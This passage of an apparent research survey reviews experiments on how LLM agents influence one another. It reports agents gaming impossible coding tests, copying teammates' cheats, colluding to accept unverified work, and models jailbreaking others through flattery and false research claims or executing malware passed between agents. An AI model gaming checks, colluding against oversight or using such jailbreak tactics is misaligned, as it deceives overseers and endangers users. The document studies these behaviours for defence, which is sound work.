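A tendency to stay consistent with the context fits the largest effects best. It can explain why a model that has granted one request grants a similar one, why some models maintain a refusal, and why agents continue a dead-end search. It fits less well with the Claude judges studied by Suttle and Lillis, which reversed their verdicts more often when they could see those verdicts. It is also unclear whether models try to be consistent with themselves or just continue any pattern in the text. Xiao and Yu's result points to the second possibility, since it made no detectable difference whose work the agent was continuing.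 A good test of commitment would make the same change, attributing the earlier agreement to another agent. If the model complied just as often, a persuader could show its target a record of another agent's concession instead of first winning one from the target.

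## Experiments on group pressure and the spread of opinions

In a group, several agents can state the same view at once, and an agent that has changed its mind can pass its new opinion on. Tests with one persuader and one target leave out both effects. Either can make a claim look better supported than it is, because five agents that copied one source provide no more evidence than the source did.

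### Agreeing with a wrong majority

In Asch's experiments, people sometimes gave a plainly wrong answer after hearing others give it. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapts these experiments for twelve open-weight models that can read images. In the main task, the model saw a reference colour and two coloured squares, and had to name the matching square. The researchers used only images that the model always got right by itself. They then told it that up to ten other participants had chosen the wrong square, and recorded the probability that it would choose that square too.

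For most models, this probability kept rising as the group grew, in some cases to nearly 100%. For a few larger models, it levelled off after three or four participants, as it does for people. Qwen2.5-VL-32B conformed much less when a fifth of the other answers were correct, and the effect almost disappeared when half were. Models also conformed more when the two colours were harder to tell apart. Their confidence in the right answer had no consistent effect on conformity.

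The other participants existed only as lines of text and the model had to reply with a single letter, so a model that just repeated the most common letter in its context would produce similar results. But copying can't explain why conformity varied with who the participants were. It was about 15% higher on average when they were authority figures such as scientists or judges, and lower when they were children or chatbots. It was also higher when they shared the model's assigned nationality, ethnicity or group letter, in some cases by nearly 60%. People also conform more to their own group. In a 1990 version of Asch's experiment described in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), public conformity was 58% with members of the participant's own group and 8% with outsiders.

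These results give conflicting evidence about whether an appeal to shared identity between AIs would work. Chatbots were unconvincing as a source and members of the model's own group were convincing, but the researchers didn't test chatbots that belonged to the model's group.

Like Asch's participants, most models also conformed more when told in the prompt that other participants would see their answer. *Trust the eye or the crowd* reports that other models, including GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5V, also abandon correct visual evidence under group pressure.

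An agent may conform in public without changing its private position. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes group conversations in which researchers gave some agents a dissenting private belief. The researchers also tested whether their prompts caused these agents to conform. Across eight models, conformity fell by only 3 percentage points on average when the researchers removed a statement that others seemed supportive, and by 14 points when they removed the goal of fitting in. Some conformity remained when they removed both.

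Afterwards, the agents privately estimated what the group thought. When 80% of the group held a view, they underestimated that share by 14 to 38 percentage points. A group of agents can therefore look united while most of its members have instructions to believe the opposite, and each agent that keeps quiet gives the others more reason to keep quiet.

### A formula for the spread of opinions

In 1990, the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published a simple model of how people's opinions change as they talk:

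x_i(t+1) = s_i Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + (1 − s_i) x_i(0)

Here x_i(t) is agent i's opinion after round t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and x_i(0) is its opinion before the discussion. The weight w_ij is how much attention agent i gives to agent j, and each agent's weights add up to 1. Σ_j adds up the others' opinions, each multiplied by its weight. The agent's openness to others is s_i. An agent with s_i = 0 always keeps its initial opinion, while one with s_i = 1 is not pulled back toward it.

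Suppose one agent stays at 1. Two others start at 0, and each divides its attention equally between the other two agents. If both have s = 0.8, they move to 0.4 after one round and 0.56 after two, and they settle at about 0.67. If both have s = 0.5, they settle at about 0.33. If both have s = 1, they settle at 1, in full agreement with the first agent.

The stubborn agent contributes 0.4 of the final 0.67 directly. The remaining 0.27 comes indirectly, through the other open agent, which passes on an opinion it got from the stubborn one.

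Whether adding open agents helps depends on how much attention the stubborn agent still gets. Ten open agents at s = 0.8 settle at about 0.29 instead of 0.67 if each pays equal attention to every other agent. But if the stubborn agent still gets half of each open agent's attention, perhaps because it writes the most confident messages, they settle at 0.67 however many there are.

### One stubborn agent among real models

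*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models follow this formula. Groups of four, six or eight agents answered multiple-choice questions about common sense or about which software tool suits a request. Each agent first answered alone, then spent ten rounds reading its neighbours' messages and revising its answer. Each time, it estimated the probability of each option. One agent was an attacker instructed to defend a particular wrong answer throughout. The experiments used six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and the smaller Ministral-3-14B.

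Their version of the formula also lets an agent hold on to its most recent opinion, which slows the discussion down. Fitted to the agents' stated probabilities, it accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the type of question. When fitted only up to round 7, it accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in rounds 8 to 10. But opinions usually settle within ten rounds, so a forecast of no change after round 7 might have done nearly as well.

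A better test is whether the formula predicts how much the attacker's position matters. In a star network, agents communicate only through a central hub, such as an orchestrator directing a team, while in a fully connected group every agent communicates with every other. The table's middle column shows the formula's results for six agents, with the attacker fixed at 1 and the others starting at 0 with s = 0.8 and equal weights. The last column shows how often agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one, on questions the group got right without an attacker.

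| Attacker's position | Others' average opinion, from the formula | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.80 | 65% |
| Fully connected group | 0.44 | 33% |
| Edge of a star | 0.28 | 24% |

The two columns measure different things, and 0.8 is only an illustrative value, so the order matters more than the numbers. A compromised orchestrator is much more dangerous than a compromised team member because the other agents hear only from the orchestrator. The measured rates may slightly overstate susceptibility because they include right answers that an honest group would also lose if it discussed the same questions again.

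Larger groups generally resisted better, but this advantage was smallest when the attacker was the hub. More stubborn and more persuasive honest agents also helped in most models, but stubborn agents find it harder to agree when they should.

The formula leaves out models' default opinions and keeps every opinion within the range of the starting ones. However, Brockers and colleagues found that pairs of models usually moved towards a particular opinion on each topic, mostly in the first round, and that agents starting further from it moved more. On contested questions, a model's default opinion can therefore affect a discussion like an extra stubborn participant.

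### Weighting agents by their record

Abedini and colleagues also tried to reduce the attention agents give an attacker. In this defence, the operator mixes in questions with known answers, scores each agent's accuracy before discussion, and puts a trust score beside every message the agent sends. The operator instructs the other agents to follow the answer with the most trust behind it, even if another answer has more votes.

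In the warm-up version, ten early questions fix the scores permanently. In the sparse version, all agents start with equal scores, which the operator updates after a random fifth of the questions. The researchers also tested an adaptive attacker, which answers the warm-up questions correctly and starts misleading the group afterwards. The table shows how often each attack succeeded:

| Model | No defence | Sparse | Warm-up | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Warm-up and sparse, adaptive attacker |
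|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |

The trust scores mostly worked well against an attacker that always defended wrong answers, but when the attacker was adaptive, fixed scores were far worse than no defence. Without trust scores, gpt-oss-120B was the hardest model to mislead, but it became the easiest once the attacker had earned a high score, presumably because it followed the operator's instruction to rely on the score. Later updates to the scores undid much of the damage, but three of the five models still did worse than with no defence.

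The method also needs questions with known answers, which many real jobs don't provide. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might target only decisions that the warm-up questions don't cover. An agent that is reliable about everything else would keep its high score and use it to influence those decisions.

### Persuasion across a network

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) used larger groups, of 18 to 42 agents, arranged in five networks copied from Twitter. One agent, the persuader, spent ten rounds arguing for a policy, such as a carbon tax. The others read a feed of posts and could write, comment, repost, like or do nothing. In half of the 4,400 runs, a second persuader argued against the policy. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

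After each round, every target answered a question that the other agents never saw. It had seven options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each one. If p_k is the probability of option k, the agent's belief is

b = Σ_k p_k (k − 1) / 6

An agent split evenly between option 4 (neutral) and option 5 (lean to agree) scores 0.58. The score picks up small shifts that a single choice would hide. But the agent's feed was still in context when it answered, so the score doesn't measure whether a belief would last once the persuader's posts were gone.

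With one persuader, 69% to 83% of targets in the four sparser networks moved at least 0.1 towards its position, depending on the model, compared with 22% to 52% in the densest network. Agents in the densest network had less room to move, because each agent's starting opinion depended on how close it was to the persuader, and nearly all of them agreed at the start. The researchers, however, attribute the difference to the network's density.

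Several other features of the experiment make it hard to tell how much the single persuader achieved. The persuader faced no real opposition, because the instructions described even the least favourable targets as undecided and open to other views. The researchers ran no comparison without a persuader, and targets that saw more of the persuader's posts didn't reliably shift further. In a small follow-up, the researchers reversed the persuader's side on four topics. GPT-4.1 agents then moved the other way, as expected if the persuader had caused the earlier shifts, but GPT-4o agents hardly moved.

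The evidence is clearer with two opposing persuaders. In all four models, targets that saw more posts from one persuader moved further towards its side. Over a whole run, the estimated shift was 0.16 to 0.26 towards the persuader that supported the policy and 0.22 to 0.32 towards the one that opposed it.

Agents that were not told to persuade also seemed to pass on influence, but much less. Posts against the policy that reached a target through another agent added up to a shift of 0.015 to 0.053. Relayed posts in favour had an effect close to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception: a relayed post against the policy affected it about as much as one directly from the persuader.

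The relayed effects are also less certain. They lost statistical significance when the researchers adjusted for the network and topic, and regained it when they also adjusted for each target's previous belief. Agents' choices partly determined what they saw, so even the direct effects may not be causal. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) also reports that persuasion weakens as it passes through several agents.

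Most of the changes in the targets' measured beliefs did not show in their messages. Fewer than 0.2% of those messages reversed a position, and about 12% softened one. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* found the opposite mismatch, with agents expressing agreement they did not privately hold. Public messages can therefore overstate or understate how far a group of agents has been persuaded, which can mislead anyone using them to predict what the group would do next.

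When a second persuader argued the opposite side, 58% of GPT-4o agents started neutral and then swung back and forth, about three times as many as with one persuader. Average opinions still ended close to what each model answers when nobody has argued with it. Adding an opposing persuader may therefore do little more than restore the model's default opinion, which helps only if that opinion is sound.

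Who can talk to whom also affects whether a group divides. *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* reports that agents discussing politics formed like-minded clusters and became polarised when they could choose their own connections. When they were placed in a random or fixed network instead, one camp came to dominate.

### Committed minorities

A small group that refuses to compromise can change the behaviour of a much larger one. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli showed this among language models in 2025 with the naming game, which *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* also describes. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick a word from a short list without consulting each other. They gain points if the words match and lose points otherwise. After many rounds, the whole population uses the same word, sometimes one that an agent on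 its own would be unlikely to pick.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different word. Once there were enough of them, the rest of the population switched from its convention to theirs. The number needed depended on the model and on which word was already established. In a 2018 experiment with people, Damon Centola and colleagues found a tipping point at about a quarter of the group.

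The Friedkin–Johnsen formula has no tipping point, so each additional stubborn agent moves the others a little further. In the naming game, a minority has little lasting effect until it passes a critical size, after which the whole group adopts its word. The difference comes from the task. An agent gains nothing from using a word that its partners don't use, so it makes sense to switch once enough of them have. The game is therefore a better guide to how a team's working habits change than to how the team comes to believe something false.

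### Debate with and without an adversary

Developers let agents discuss their answers because discussion often makes them more accurate. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), debate consistently corrected errors that single agents made on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that going from two agents to six raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.6% on mathematics problems, and from 66.6% to 70.2% on problems with images. Extra rounds of discussion made little difference in *M3MAD-Bench* and slightly lowered accuracy in *Voting or Consensus?*.

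The harm an adversary does can outweigh these gains. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) put one agent into a debate to argue confidently for wrong answers. It lowered the group's accuracy by 10% to 40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. More agents, more rounds and simple warnings in the prompt didn't reliably help. Letting agents look up documents and generating several arguments to keep the best are common ways of improving answers, but both sometimes made things worse because they could make a flawed argument seem more credible.

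This appears to contradict Abedini and colleagues, who found that larger groups resisted better. An earlier experiment, *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024), suggests how both findings can be true. Adding honest agents raised the group's accuracy, but accuracy still fell by a similar proportion during the debate. The extra agents made the group more accurate at the start but did not weaken the adversary's influence on each honest agent. The Friedkin–Johnsen formula gives the same result when the attacker's share of each agent's attention stays constant as the group grows.

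Debate can also produce wrong answers when every agent is honest. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* found that models often dropped correct answers in response to their peers' reasoning, and that accuracy could fall even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models discussed photographs of plants. Grok 4.20 was among the least accurate and changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases, but Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when explaining why it had changed a verdict. Although Grok had not been instructed to hold its position, it influenced Qwen-VL much as an attacker might.

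Discussion also makes agents' errors less independent. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70% of the time. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared agents that debated for three rounds with agents that reconsidered their answers alone. Debate brought limited gains in accuracy and made the agents more likely to be unanimously wrong. As the debate continued, the group's vote became equivalent to that of fewer and fewer independent voters.

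An operator who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability will therefore be most misled after a long discussion. An easy precaution is to record each agent's answer before it reads any others. If the agents disagreed at first and then all adopted one agent's view, the operator knows to check that agent's evidence before counting the votes.

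## Experiments on the spread of cheating

An agent might also break a rule without anyone trying to persuade it, just because it has seen another agent break it, as people do when they rely on social proof. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this with reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by cheating instead of doing the task.

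### A test that correct code fails

Vaid's agents wrote short programs that had to pass a set of tests. The problems came from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which changed one test in each problem to require a wrong answer. For example, a problem might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers but include a test that requires 7 not to be prime. Correct code fails that test, so an agent can pass it only by cheating, perhaps with a line that gives the wrong answer for 7 alone. Vaid's instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

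Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most experiments, an automatic system labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Because correct code always failed the faulty test, the system accepted cheating submissions and rejected honest ones.

Vaid ran 17 experiments and fixed the predictions and analysis for each in advance. In some, live teammates produced the record. In many of the others, Vaid planted a record and changed one feature at a time, such as the label on a cheat, while keeping the problems the same. The total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once for every round it worked. The experiments covered five OpenAI models and Claude Opus 5.5, but at least four in five agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, and the results below are for Luna unless otherwise stated.

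### The effect of an accepted cheat

When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. The difference came from one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases (44%) when their instructions included that sentence. Team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 cases (6%) without it.

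In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat is likely to tempt the next. A later experiment avoided the difficulty by planting a set number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
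|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test.

Rejecting a cheat made other agents less likely to copy it, but many still did. When the record showed an accepted cheat, 96% of agents copied it. When an extra line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, 68% copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the agents that then saw the cheat and the reviewer's label, 34% cheated, compared with 6% of agents given an empty record and no explanation of how acceptance worked.

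### Method, permission or imitation

An agent might copy a cheat for at least three reasons. It may learn a method it hadn't thought of, conclude that the method is allowed, or imitate another agent simply because they are teammates.

Learning how to cheat explains part of the effect. Agents working alone cheated in 4 of 60 cases, and in 12 of 60 when they could see a working cheat with no author and no label. This also helps explain why agents copied rejected cheats. But some agents cheated without seeing an example, when they had only seen evidence that honest code wouldn't pass. When six honest teammates had all failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record.

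Vaid favours permission as the main explanation because the sentence about acceptance produced cheating even without an example. Instructions can also have large effects on agents working alone. Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating on one set of problems from 92% to 1% by rewording its instructions. However, an agent could infer from an "accepted" label both that the system approved of the cheat and that the cheat worked. An agent that was only trying to get its code to pass would respond to the label in the same way as one that took it for permission. The audit line doesn't separate these explanations either, because it both withdrew the approval and reported a penalty.

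Vaid also used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to look for signs of permission in the small model Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 0 was the model working alone and 1 was the model told that cheating was permitted, a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The confidence intervals overlapped, so this is weak evidence that the label itself registered as permission.

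The evidence that agents imitate teammates in particular is weaker. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat presented as a teammate's work, but 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it was presented in the record as their own earlier attempt. In the first experiment, attributing the cheat to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference. The agents in that experiment also wrote their own code rather than copying the example word for word.

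The experiments therefore show that seeing a cheat and seeing its label have separate effects. They don't show whether the label works by suggesting that cheating is allowed or that it will succeed. They also can't fully separate learning a method from a model's general tendency to continue whatever is in its context.

### New problems and larger networks

Vaid next gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. But the first problem was still in their context, and most of those that had seen the cheat had probably cheated on that problem themselves. Their own earlier cheating may have influenced them more than their teammate's, as in the foot-in-the-door effect. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap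 narrowed to 39% versus 32%.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw the unlabelled code its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents posted no messages, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

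Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Vaid controlled only the planted agents, so some of this gap may come from differences between problems and rounds. In other teams of 256, only 2 of 159 agents cheated when the record was empty, so the size of the group was not the cause. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The cheating seems to have depended on agents seeing a cheat, or at least having one in their context.

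Honest agents could slow the spread by posting warnings that named the faulty test and the rule. In the networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. Warnings were much less effective once the system had approved the cheat. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when it was labeled "accepted".

### When a bad example matters less

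Other experiments found smaller or less consistent effects. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested 420 teams on similar impossible problems. A scripted teammate said that it had cheated and that everyone does, said that it had left the faulty test failing and reported it, or stayed silent. Across seven models, 66.2% of agents cheated when the teammate said it had cheated, 55.7% when it said it had reported the test, and 62.9% when it stayed silent.

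Models varied widely around these averages. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time with a silent teammate, 98% after the admission and 45% after the honest message. The two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did, usually before the teammate had posted anything. These instructions didn't explicitly forbid special cases, and they put agents under more pressure than Vaid's did by telling them they had already failed three times. Many agents therefore cheated so often with a silent teammate that their rates couldn't rise much.

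The admission also changed how agents justified cheating. Among those that cheated, 13.7% called it normal practice after the admission, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. Several described it as the team's norm, although only one teammate had said so.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models to cheat and then showed their code to other models. After seeing ten examples from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Hu and colleagues note that a low rate can mean that a model couldn't carry out the cheat. The results show that Claude Opus 5.5's perfect record in Vaid's experiments doesn't extend to every Claude model and every kind of cheat. However, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in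 Reasoning Models* (2026) found that Claude models exploited flawed tasks least often of the models it tested.

Their analysis shows when a cheat should spread along a chain of agents. Suppose each agent reads *k* passing submissions from the agent before it. It cheats with probability *θ* if exactly one of them is a cheat, and passes honestly with probability *u* if none is. While cheats are rare, each step multiplies their share of the passing work by about

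R = *kθ* / *u*

With *k* = 5 and *θ* = 0.1, cheats die out if agents pass honestly 80% of the time (R ≈ 0.6), but double at each step if agents pass honestly 25% of the time (R = 2). This is because cheats make up a smaller share of accepted submissions when more honest solutions pass. In Vaid's task, no honest solution could pass, so every accepted submission was a cheat. Cheating would probably spread more slowly in work where honest solutions usually succeed.

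Evidence from outside programming is also mixed. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models that chose suppliers under an environmental rule that nearly doubled the price. Breaking this rule takes no special method, so a peer's example could only affect what an agent thought was acceptable or likely to be punished. News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance in only two models. News that a peer had been fined had a larger effect, raising Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92% when enforcement was weak. At least in this setting, the consequences of breaking the rule seem to have mattered more than the bad example.

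### Two agents that stop checking each other

Agents can also learn to break a rule together without either one starting out as a cheat. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, study this in a game designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang. Two agents play ten episodes and remember all of them. Each episode has four steps:

1. Each agent does its own task, such as checking a program for bugs.
2. The agents exchange messages, with room for about 1,000 characters from each.
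3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows it to accept only if it has received the complete log of that work, which is thousands of characters long.
4. Each agent learns whether its verdict matched the true quality of the work, earns points if it did, and writes a private note for later episodes.

The log never fits into the messages, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject the other agent's work. But that work is correct about 87% of the time, and when it is, the feedback marks the rejection as wrong. If the work is correct with probability *p*, accepting it earns 10*p* points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*). At 87%, breaking the rule earns an average of 8.7 points and following it earns 1.3.

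In the original study, 93.6% of games across ten models included at least one episode in which both agents accepted without the log, which Luo and colleagues call collusion. On the ten task sequences used for testing, the share of episodes with collusion ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Collusion increased as the feedback accumulated. Of 100 Qwen3.6-27B agents, 98 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log.

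"Collusion" may suggest more coordination than there was. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) examined 45 pairs of agents that had colluded in a version of this game. Only nine pairs had begun with an explicit agreement, and the others had relaxed the rule without one. One could also argue that the agents were adapting sensibly to a rule that nobody could satisfy, but an agent that accepts everything also accepts faulty work.

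Cahyono tested the effect of the reward separately from the partner's influence. None of the 45 pairs that played without any reward colluded. Once agents had begun colluding, however, they continued after learning that the rewards had stopped in 56% to 100% of episodes, depending on the model. Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion completely.

When a new agent replaced one member of a colluding pair and there was no reward, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, although its partner often did. The newcomer may not have known how its partner was voting, so this was a weak test of the effect of exposure. When the reward stayed in place, the pair colluded within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6 Luna, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. This was mainly because the old partner was already accepting unverified work. The newcomer wasn't clearly quicker to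 accept it than an agent in a new pair.

### Training agents to keep the rule

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with a reward that depends on the evidence behind a verdict:

| What the agent received | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log, correct work | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log, faulty work | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

They also rewarded the model for doing its own task correctly. A comparison model trained without this reward became worse at its own tasks. During the game, the agents still saw the original feedback that marked rule-following as wrong.

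After 192 training games, the share of episodes with collusion fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, while success on the agents' own tasks barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. In games where the log could be sent, the model accepted 92.3% of work after receiving the complete log, about the same as before, so it hadn't simply learned to reject everything. It still accepted work without the complete log in 33% of verdicts in those games, down from 47.5%.

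The trained model also resisted an untrained partner, accepting that partner's work without the log in 8.5% of verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position. But the untrained partner didn't follow the trained model's example, and accepted work without the log about as often as before.

The training has been tried on only one model and one kind of rule, and it requires a reliable way to check that the evidence arrived. If the rule itself is the problem, fixing it may be simpler. When Cahyono let colluding agents send complete logs, the agents accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

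### Recruitment without a recruiter

In these experiments, an example or a reward often led agents to cheat, as one might expect a recruiter's appeal to do. Vaid added an actual appeal, a chat message in which the cheater endorsed its approach, but it made almost no difference. With the message, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without it.

An agent can copy a cheat without being recruited. Vaid's agents each submitted their own solution and had no shared goal. The colluding reviewers come closer to recruitment, because the arrangement lasted and each agent earned points when the other accepted its correct work. But they colluded mostly because of the feedback.

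The effect of seeing another agent cheat can also be hard to separate from the effect of being persuaded to cheat. In some of the chains Hu and colleagues studied, Gemini 3.1 Pro's written justifications for cheating became more frequent and more persuasive as the cheats passed from agent to agent, although nobody had told the agents to persuade anyone.

It therefore makes sense to use "recruitment" for the result, meaning that an agent has started working towards a shared goal, and to establish the cause separately. Finding an invitation in the messages doesn't show that it worked, because the agents may also have seen others succeed by breaking the rule. The same caution applies to real cases such as the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, which Luo and colleagues cite. A monitor that searches only for invitations would miss agents that joined in after reading a teammate's code.

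## Security tests of jailbreaks passed between agents

In security tests, by contrast, an attacker sends a model a harmful request, often through another agent, for example to get dangerous information or private data, or to install malware. Many of these tests count an attack as successful if it works once in several attempts, so their success rates, which can look alarming, aren't directly comparable with the results of the persuasion experiments.

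### Models that talk other models out of refusing

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, instructed four reasoning models to jailbreak nine models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in both groups. The researchers wrote 70 harmful requests on subjects such as weapons and cybercrime. For each request, the attacker planned its own approach and had a ten-turn conversation with the target. GPT-4.1 and two of the targets, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, scored the replies from 0 to 5. An attack succeeded if it earned the top score, which meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

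The paper reports an overall success rate of 97.14%, but this means only that at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target succeeded on 68 of the 70 requests. The rates for individual targets varied enormously:

| Target | Requests on which at least one attacker succeeded |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
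| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

Success also depended on which model was the attacker. DeepSeek-R1 jailbroke at least one target on 90% of the requests, while Qwen3-235B did so on only 13%. Qwen3 often told the target what tactics it was using, or got confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

When the researchers made the same requests of the targets directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to only about 4%. The gap between 4% and 90% probably overstates the effect of persuasion, because the researchers made each direct request only once, while the four attackers could send up to 40 messages in total. A better control would repeat the direct request just as often.

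The attackers used flattery or built rapport in 85% of cases, and in 69% they presented the request as educational or as research. The stated purpose was false, so many of these attacks relied on deception as well as persuasion. The study shows that a model can automate jailbreaking, but not that targets trust other AIs, because the messages appeared to come from an ordinary user.

In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to persuade targets over five turns. At each turn, the model analyses the target's last reply, chooses one of 40 tactics from social psychology and writes a message. Training rewarded success, especially early success. They trained a separate version of the attacker for each of four targets, and these versions succeeded on 87.3% of requests on average.

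There is little evidence that the persuasion tactics made the difference, because the best rival method succeeded on 86.2% of requests without a list of them. Long conversations also contributed less than the design suggests, since 63% to 71% of requests succeeded with the first message. The same classifier supplied the training reward and graded the final test, so the attacker may partly have learned what that classifier counts as harmful. The attacker never used 13 of the 40 tactics, including reciprocity and appeals to loyalty, but this reflects what it learned to prefer and doesn't show that the targets would have resisted them.

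Attackers trained against more resistant targets were more successful against other models. The attacker trained against Gemma-2-9B succeeded on 85% of requests to the other three targets, compared with 57% for the one trained against the easily jailbroken Mistral-7B. Wei and colleagues found something similar in simulated trials, where stubborn jurors led persuaders to fabricate more evidence.

All of PsychJail's targets were old open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so its success rate is weak evidence about current models. The best recent evidence is on prompt injection rather than conversation. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt publicly known exploits and found that an older model still followed most of them, while current models followed at most half. Newer models therefore seem more resistant, though half is still a high rate for attacks developers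 already know about.

### Whether models trust agents more than people

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to get eighteen models to run malware on a test machine. The instruction came from the user, from a document the model looked up, or from a second agent that had read such a document. Seventeen models ran the malware when the instruction came from the user, fifteen when it came from the document, and all eighteen when it came from the second agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B refused only the instruction in the document, while Llama 4 refused both that and the user's. The researchers conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

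The test's design allows a simpler explanation than trust in other agents. The agent that ran the malware was more a subordinate than a peer, since its only job was to carry out the calling agent's instructions and return the results. Even Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to treat messages from an agent that directs it as it would an operator's or a user's. The messages also differed. The user and the document surrounded the command with urgent, manipulative text, while the calling agent passed on only the command, which may have looked less suspicious. To measure trust in agents, the researchers would have had to send the same text and change only the sender.

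The 100% figure also counts a model as vulnerable if any of up to 18 attempts succeeded. But one of the six versions of the attack worked on every model when it came through the other agent, so the result doesn't depend entirely on lucky attempts.

Passing a request through another agent sometimes made it safer. Lupinacci and colleagues gave three of the models a tool that could only test network connections. The attack still worked when it came from the user or the document, but failed when it came through the other agent, because the tool received only the network address and not the harmful part. With a more flexible tool, the attack worked again on all three models.

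Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on current models. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) later tested attacks on a team of six agents that analysed financial documents, also using older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B). Injected instructions succeeded most often through tool output (43%), followed by messages between agents (31%) and user input (19%). These figures are for whichever model was most vulnerable to each attack, so typical rates would be lower. The attacks also differed by route, so this study doesn't isolate the effect of the sender either.

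Buyl and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence on how the sender's identity affects persuasion. They found that telling targets they were talking to another AI barely made them easier to persuade. An agent's role in the system probably matters much more than whether it is an AI.

### Messages that copy themselves

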